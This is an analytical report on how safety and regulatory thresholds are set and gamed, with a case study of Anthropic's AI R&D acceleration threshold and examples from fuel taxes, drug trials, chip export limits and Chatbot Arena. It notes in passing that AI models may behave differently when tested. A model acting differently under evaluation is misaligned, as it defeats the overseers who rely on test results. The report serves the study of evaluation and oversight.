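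Numerical cutoffs did not settle whether a model passed, either. xAI wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the cutoff made no exception for programming models. xAI also didn't say whether the model met the 1-in-20 condition. xAI's June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) sorts model behaviours into potential for abuse, concerning tendencies, and abilities with both good and bad uses. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and ranked Anthropic first.

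### What gives these verdicts legal force

Until recently, a company that ignored its own threshold risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they assess whether a model has reached one, and what safeguards they apply. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed.

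California sets none of the thresholds. A developer can raise one if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law enforces whatever the company has promised, so a vague promise is safer for the company than an exact one. A company can easily breach a promised sixfold buffer, but if it promised a "strong" argument, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the argument fell short.

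The legally binding document may also differ from the company's well-known safety policy. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* with its own risk tiers. An employee who thinks a model has crossed a threshold therefore has to find out which document contains that threshold.

The EU specifies the method in more detail. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models can sign and follow it as a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead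 with the model until it has reduced the risk.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that the company's tests failed to draw out, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people may get around. The first two are the unknown terms in the rule-out inequality, and the Code adds the third. Anthropic's view that it can't specify tests far ahead fits poorly with the requirement for measurable tiers, although the Code allows other criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

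Breaches of the AI Act can bring much larger penalties than breaches of SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. But the Code gives no figure for the safety margin. The Commission can ask a company to justify the margin it chose, but would have to judge the answer using much the same tests and expert opinions as the company did.

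## A borderline case: had AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, with a benchmark figure of 1.9. The automated-research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is 2. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet that threshold. The next day, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold.

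Anthropic's policy sets a numerical capability threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. The number helped less than one might expect in applying the threshold, because the policy doesn't say how to measure the pace or what to do when the measurement is uncertain.

### What counts as doubling

The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. The company will consider it met in either of two situations. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration has these conditions:

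- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
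- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Because these gains compound, a year at double the pace has to multiply effective compute by about 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18 (2 × 9).

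Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and the example shows how large the difference is. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes a step further with a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

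pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates that doubling it takes four to nine times as much. She thinks the current figure may be nearer ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which on Cotra's model is roughly the speedup needed to double the pace of progress.

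### From "less than 2" to 1.97

Anthropic reports on this threshold in its Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that the argument overlooked that AI might substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

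Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covered the models it had on July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

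METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

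METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than 2" also fits 1.2, which is far below the cutoff. The public version gave the verdict under the point-estimate rule but not how close the estimate was to the cutoff.

### METR's own estimate

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*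 (2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those with clear instructions and gradable results. METR added that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

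The main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included unreleased models, dating them by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 across Anthropic's system cards, and attributes the further rise to 1.9 to the newly included internal models.

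The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that the steps on a capability scale may differ in size matters a great deal here, because stretching the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

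dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies a little over 15 points a year before. An exact doubling would be about 30.5, so the difference between 1.9 and 2 amounts to a point and a half over a whole year. Pairs of models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same underlying model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. If the fit also allows for a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, the later slope is only 1.63 times the earlier one.

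### The chance that the true factor exceeds 2

A rough calculation shows how little 1.9 can decide. It is an illustration, not METR's own figure, and it assumes that the benchmark interval describes the probable true values, that nobody had better information beforehand, and that errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale suits a ratio because it treats doubling and halving as equal distances. The standard error is then

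(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.159

If the distribution is centred on the estimate of 1.9, the cutoff lies

(ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159 = 0.32

standard errors above the centre, and the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 37%. But 1.9 is not in the middle of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. Centring the distribution there puts the cutoff 0.15 standard errors below the centre and raises the chance to about 56%. A civil court that asked whether a doubling was more likely than not would get opposite answers from the same published interval.

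An interval centred on 1.9 would have to be about six times narrower to exclude 2. If the errors behaved like ordinary sampling error, that would take about 37 times as much data. A device maker can recruit more patients, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and even with better scores it would still have to decide which models to include and how to stretch the scale.

The verdict therefore depends on the decision rule, and the policy doesn't contain one. Under the point-estimate rule, the pace had not doubled, because 1.9 is below the threshold. If Anthropic had to rule out a doubling, it couldn't, because the interval extends to 2.8. If somebody had to prove a doubling, they couldn't either, because the interval starts at 1.5.

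Comparing how bad the two mistakes would be gives a clearer answer. With a 37% chance of a real doubling, Anthropic should declare the threshold met if missing a doubling is at least 1.7 times as bad as announcing one wrongly. With a 56% chance, it should do so even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Much of what Anthropic plans at this threshold would also be useful if the true factor were 1.8: ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work with AI searching them for threats, systematic alignment assessments, and outside review of its Risk Reports. Its promise to delay development could be more of a burden, but applies only if certain conditions about competitors are met. Declaring the threshold met is therefore easy to defend, whether or not the true factor is above 2.

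### Which baseline, and how much was AI

The calculation so far uses METR's baseline, which differs slightly from the one in the policy. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was an unusually slow period for the company, the factor is too high. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

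The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's results provide some support for this. On three of four measures, the best fit gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, but the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

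This would matter under the policy even if the measured factor were exactly right. Suppose better training methods alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.3 times the old rate. Doubling the pace expected without AI's help would then mean reaching 2.6 times the old rate. An estimate of 1.9 is well below that, although 2.6 is still inside the interval.

METR distinguished what started the acceleration from what sustained it. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the start of the acceleration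 well. It is harder to tell from public data whether the pace would have lasted without AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

If the 80% is right and the contributions simply add, AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so on its own it would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25. But the policy requires only that a doubling be plausibly and substantially attributable to automation, and a best guess of 80% easily satisfies that. This requirement sets a standard of proof for attribution but no numerical threshold, and the policy sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

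Based on METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion does not necessarily conflict with the view of most researchers at METR and Anthropic, because hers is about early November and theirs is about July 15.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, and Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph in its filings. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. In the amended filing, Anthropic also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

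On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The Mythos 5.2 system card, dated November 9, makes a narrower judgment. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's entire research staff.

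Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one existing model and the filing is about the pace of improvement across models, including some that don't exist yet. For example, if Anthropic had observed a factor of 1.9 so far and forecast 2.4 for the coming year, no current model would have met the threshold, but the company would "expect" a doubling, which is enough under the policy.

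There is a good reason to allow this, which is that much of Anthropic's evidence comes from lagging indicators, as the company acknowledged in the filing. On dprkay's figures, a pace of 2 and a pace of 1.5 differ by less than eight points a year on the index, or less than two points after three months, which is hardly more than the difference between two versions of one model. By the time benchmarks could distinguish the two paces, Anthropic would have done months of faster research under the old precautions.

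The condition's weakness is its lack of a time limit. A company would meet the requirement to "expect" a doubling whether it predicted one next quarter or in five years. The policy also doesn't specify how confident the forecaster must be, so the same estimate could support a determination in November or justify waiting until spring.

### What outsiders could check

Readers could compare the filing with the policy, and could refit the published index scores as dprkay did, but they could not check the forecasts behind the determination. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages by November 12. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

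METR's assessment could not fill the gap, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Readers therefore cannot verify the 80% attributed to AI either. METR found that even inside the company, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

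Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is convincing for details of training methods but less convincing for the forecast itself, since a competitor would learn little about how to build a better model from an expected speedup factor with a range and a date.

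METR's independence was also limited, in ways it mostly disclosed itself. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it still wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's judgment does not cover Anthropic's determination, which the company announced five days after METR published its assessment.

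## How behaviour changes near a cutoff

Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, although an estimate of 1.9 would have let it argue that it had not. Companies near a cutoff usually have more to gain from landing on the favourable side, and a small change is often enough to get them there.

The American Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars with poor fuel economy, gives carmakers the most reason to improve cars that fall just short of a cutoff. According to Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, a carmaker owes $5,400 on a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon and $4,500 on one rated at 14.5. Economists call a jump like this a notch. Over 150,000 miles, the improvement from 14.4 to 14.5 saves about 72 gallons of fuel, so the tax falls by about $12.50 for each gallon saved. Improving a car from 13.5 to 14.4 saves nearly 700 gallons but earns no tax cut. If the tax rose smoothly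 with fuel use, every gallon saved would reduce it by the same amount.

A company can get across a cutoff by making a real improvement, as when a carmaker fits lighter parts so that the car burns less fuel. It can also redesign a product to meet only the letter of the rule. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats. Adjusting hiring software until its impact ratio reaches 0.80 can be a redesign of this kind. A company can also publish only its favourable results, or test the same product repeatedly until it passes.

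Real improvement reduces the harm the law addresses. A redesign exploits proxy error, because it changes the measurement but may leave the harm unchanged. Selective reporting and repeated attempts mostly exploit sampling error, since the product stays the same and the official sees only its luckiest result.

It isn't always obvious which of these has happened. Some cars with manual gearboxes force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Sallee and Slemrod mention a popular belief that carmakers install this feature to reduce the tax, and that drivers can buy kits to disable it. With the feature, the car uses less fuel in the test, but perhaps not on the road.

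### Looking for bunching

If nobody were aiming at a cutoff, there should be about as many products just above it as just below. Bunching is an unusual excess of products on the favourable side. McCrary (2008) developed the standard test for it in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*.

The researcher first sorts the cases into narrow bins and counts them, making sure that no bin straddles the cutoff. On each side separately, the researcher then fits a straight line to the heights of the nearby bins, giving most weight to the nearest ones, and extends the line to the cutoff. (A single curve through all the bins would smooth away the jump.) This gives two estimates of the density of cases at the cutoff, f₊ from above and f₋ from below, and the size of the jump is

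θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If there are 50% more cases just above the cutoff than just below, θ is about 0.41. Dividing θ by its standard error shows whether chance could easily explain the difference, as with a gap between two hiring rates.

McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives. The Democratic vote share in House elections showed no jump at 50%, as expected when nobody can control the exact result. Votes on bills within the House showed a large jump there. Representatives vote in public and deal with each other year after year, so they can trade votes and check that others keep their promises.

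The statistical test can show that people respond to a cutoff, but not how they respond. A maker who improves a car to 14.5 and then stops adds to the same cluster of results as one who tampers with the car's test, so someone has to examine the cars to tell the two apart.

A smooth distribution doesn't rule out manipulation either. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides which pupils go to summer school. They fail some pupils who barely passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass the same number who barely failed but would not benefit. The changes cancel out, so a statistical test for a jump at the cutoff finds nothing. There is also often too little data to rule out a large jump. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests on data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of the tests could not rule out an upward jump of 50%.

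This is a serious problem for training-compute thresholds. Suppose eight new models were just below California's cutoff of 10^26 operations and three were just above. If each model were equally likely to be on either side, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least eight of the 11 would be below the cutoff. A regulator could not conclude from this that developers were avoiding the cutoff, even if every developer published its compute figures.

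### Fuel economy and the tax line

Sallee and Slemrod obtained tax records for 1,221 entries from 1991 to 2009, when the tax changed at every rating ending in .5. They found 150 models with ratings ending in .5, just on the favourable side of a cutoff, and 99 with ratings ending in .4. If the two endings were equally likely, the probability of 150 or more of the 249 models ending in .5 would be 0.0007. Allowing for the overall shape of the distribution barely changed the result.

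Sallee and Slemrod found no bunching at ratings ending in .5 among passenger cars too efficient to owe the tax, or among light trucks, which are exempt. This suggests that the bunching among taxed cars does not come from some quirk of engines or of the test. Taxed cars with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side of a cutoff, by about ten percentage points for a tenfold increase in sales. This makes sense if modifying a model has a fixed cost, because the maker saves the tax on every car it sells.

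US rules require carmakers to report all valid tests and average them, so a carmaker can't simply repeat the test and report only the best result. Most of the bunching therefore probably comes from small physical changes, such as better lubricants, a reprogrammed engine or panels under the car that smooth the air flow. These are real improvements, but Sallee and Slemrod calculate that they reduced welfare overall. Carmakers spent money on the tenths of a mile per gallon that affected their tax, when the same money could have saved more fuel elsewhere.

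Carmakers also adjusted their cars just enough to get a higher number on the fuel-economy label, even where no tax was at stake. The label shows fuel economy rounded to a whole number, so 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30. A regulator who publishes results in broad categories can therefore create a cutoff without meaning to.

### Drug trials and the significance line

For a drug company, the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for bunching in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The trials were in phase II, which usually involves few patients, or phase III, the larger stage on which the FDA mainly relies. They converted each p-value to a z-score:

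z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes a z of 1.96.

There was no spike just above 1.96, although earlier studies had found such spikes in academic journals. Adda and colleagues also used a newer density test by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, which doesn't require sorting the data into bins. It found a significant jump in only one group, phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest. In that group, the number of results stayed high well above 1.96. This suggests that some companies left out unfavourable results rather than nudging borderline ones over the threshold, which would have produced a narrow spike. The researchers found no meaningful jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

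Innocent reporting habits can look like manipulation. Colgate-Palmolive reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, almost certainly meaning "0.05 or less". Adda and colleagues left the company out of their analysis because these entries alone would have produced a large spike at a z-score of 1.96, the equivalent of a p-value of 0.05.

In company trials, the share of significant results also rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. In trials run by universities, governments and other non-commercial sponsors, it was about 35% in both phases. The rise in company trials could reflect cheating, but companies also abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, which saves money and spares patients pointless trials. To account for this, Adda and colleagues matched the trials of each drug across phases, estimated how likely companies were to continue after a given result,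 and used this to predict the phase III results.

For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points, and dropped drugs could explain all but 3.4 of these, a remainder small enough to be chance. For smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points and 18.4 remained unexplained. The method assumes that a drug will have about the same z in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, which could be wrong because a larger trial should give an effective drug a higher z. But the method explained most of the rise for the large companies, so the unexplained rise for the small ones is still suspicious. Small companies also have less reputation to lose if somebody catches them hiding a result.

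### A chip designed to the export limit

In October 2022, the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* explains that the limit combined a processing performance threshold with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip for AI, exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

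A month later, Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that Nvidia was selling a replacement, the A800, with a rate of 400. About $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales had been at risk. An analyst told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100, but that its slower connection was a clear downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips. The rule therefore had some effect, though probably less than its drafters wanted.

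Nvidia correctly said that the chip met the government's "clear test". The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the restriction by keeping the chip within whichever limit was easier to meet. If exceeding either limit had been enough to restrict a chip, Nvidia would have had to keep it within both.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that the government would remove the data-exchange limit. Chips would need a licence if they exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around the rule with a larger number of smaller chips.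 Officials said the new limit would cover the A800 and its successor, the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

The bureau also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limits, and gave itself 25 days to decide whether each sale needed a licence. A company that designs a chip to fall just below the limits then faces a review instead of an automatic pass.

Nvidia responded by designing another chip for China, the H20, to meet the new limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later. The latest rule covers where chips go as well as how fast they are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new restrictions from November 2026 on sales to third-party data centres in countries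 under an arms embargo, and licence requirements for five more countries.

### Trying until something passes

Nvidia had to redesign its chip, but a company can sometimes pass by submitting an unchanged product again. If each attempt has a probability p of passing and the attempts are independent, the probability of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a 20% chance of passing on each try has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, because 0.8^10 is about 0.11. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% over ten tries, a regulator would have to reduce the chance on each try to about 0.5%.

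AI developers have had a similar opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before the company released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

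*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to LMArena without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operator replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who may choose the higher score benefits from that noise.

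The size of that advantage is disputed. The experiment's margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the highest of 27 scores for identical models would on average be about 22 points too high. LMArena estimated a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but LMArena objected that these relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Singh and colleagues' paper also gives conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

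LMArena's best argument is that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer choosing the version whose style appeals most to Arena's voters. LMArena considers that choice a useful way to find the best model, but this depends on whether the voters want what other users want. The programmer Simon Willison also pointed out that outsiders lose useful information about a developer when it quietly withdraws its weaker versions.

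Developers can also train on the questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena noted that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

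Meta's Llama 4 entry raised a different problem because it was a version customised to please human voters. Willison (2025) records the operator saying that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer that shows a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. But the policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Scores from before release stay "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

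### When a poor product is worth submitting

A regulator might expect a 5% false-pass rate to discourage companies with bad products, since they will fail 19 times out of 20. Whether it does depends on what a pass is worth. A company that knows its product is bad can still expect to profit from submitting it if

false-pass rate × reward for passing > cost of the test

The economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed in 2016 that regulators take applicants' payoffs into account when they set the false-pass rate. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the reason with a drug trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, because a 5% chance of approval is worth only $5 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, the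 same company would gain $40 million on average.

Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. If approval is worth $1 billion and all the companies run trials, on average one ineffective drug will pass for every 0.8 effective ones, so about 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective. If approval is worth only $100 million, companies with ineffective drugs don't run trials, and every approved drug works.

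In the $1 billion case, the regulator can discourage ineffective drugs by reducing the false-pass rate below 1%. Bates and colleagues use 0.5%, at which a company with an ineffective drug would again expect to lose $5 million. The lower rate would also make effective drugs less likely to pass, which their example leaves out. With an ordinary one-sided test and the same number of patients, an effective drug's chance of passing would fall from 80% to about 46%. Restoring it to 80% would take nearly 90% more patients, though the more expensive trial would itself discourage companies from testing ineffective drugs.

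The example assumes that companies know whether their drugs work. Many don't, and a company that hopes its drug works has more reason to run a trial than one that knows its drug is useless. But companies that dislike risk will run trials of useless drugs less often than the formula predicts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) reviews several extensions of *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, including work on risk-averse companies and on markets where companies differ.

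Developers have much more reason to submit bad models when tests are cheap. If running a benchmark costs $1,000 and a pass is worth $1 million, a bad model is worth submitting whenever its chance of passing is above 0.1%. It is also worth resubmitting after every failure, because the cost and the chance of passing stay the same.

### Remedies for gaming

Preregistration means choosing the outcome and analysis in advance, as device makers do with a primary endpoint. The absence of a spike in the ClinicalTrials.gov results is encouraging, and Adda and colleagues recommend similar registries in other fields. But it doesn't prove that registration works, because the spike could also be absent because registries, unlike journals, don't select for significant results. Registration also achieves little if companies can leave out the results. Adda and colleagues cite evidence that smaller companies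 comply less well with reporting requirements, and suggest that enforcers pay them particular attention. They also warn that stricter disclosure could discourage some companies from running trials.

Counting every attempt deals directly with repeated testing. The diagnostic program with a true rate of 88% has a 33% chance of scoring at least 90 out of 100. If its maker can run ten such tests and submit the best score, the chance rises to about 98%. If the official averages all ten scores, as American regulators do with fuel-economy tests, the chance falls to about 3%. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Counting every attempt is probably the easiest effective remedy, though it can't include practice tests that a developer runs on its own computers.

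Keeping the test questions secret makes practising for the test less useful, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. It may still learn about them from its scores if it can submit many versions. Secrecy doesn't prevent lucky passes, and it makes a verdict harder to challenge, since a company that fails can't check whether the questions were fair. A regulator could reduce this last problem by publishing old questions as it replaces them.

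Audits can check whether the product on sale is the one that passed. Arena's written confirmation helps, but an inspector who buys the product and tests it again doesn't have to trust the seller. AI models may behave differently when tested, so evidence from ordinary use also matters.

A regulator can also change the measure once companies have adapted to it, as the US did with chips, but frequent changes make a rule harder to follow. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that the first chip rule was so complex that cautious firms would stop legitimate exports too. Others wanted more time before such rules took effect. The bureau agreed that delay helps companies comply, but said that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment and parts it wanted to restrict.

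## Tiers, probabilities and other alternatives to a single line

Averaging every attempt or hiding the test questions makes a cutoff harder to game, but a program scoring 90.1% may still reach every hospital while one scoring 89.9% reaches none. Statisticians, lawyers and regulators have proposed several procedures that make this jump smaller or set the cutoff at a better point.

### A third verdict

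An official who must pass or fail a program after 100 scans will often be close to guessing. A sequential test adds a third verdict, which is to keep testing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies.

The official first picks a true rate that is clearly bad and one that is clearly good, say 88% and 92%. After every scan, the official calculates how much likelier the results would be from the good program than from the bad one:

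L = (0.92/0.88)^(number right) × (0.08/0.12)^(number wrong)

Each right answer multiplies this likelihood ratio by about 1.045, and each wrong answer multiplies it by two-thirds. If α is the tolerated chance of passing a program at 88%, and β the tolerated chance of failing one at 92%, Wald's boundaries are

pass if L ≥ (1 − β)/α

fail if L ≤ β/(1 − α)

Testing continues between the boundaries. The first boundary works because any run of results that ends in a pass is at least (1 − β)/α times as likely from the good program as from the bad one. The good program passes about 1 − β of the time, so the bad one can pass only about α of the time. The same reasoning gives the second boundary.

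With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. A program with 92 right out of 100 has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so the official keeps testing. If the program continues to get 92% right, the ratio reaches 5.4 after 200 scans and 12.7 after 300, and the program passes at scan 350. A program that makes no mistakes passes after 67 scans, and one that gets 80% right fails after about 65.

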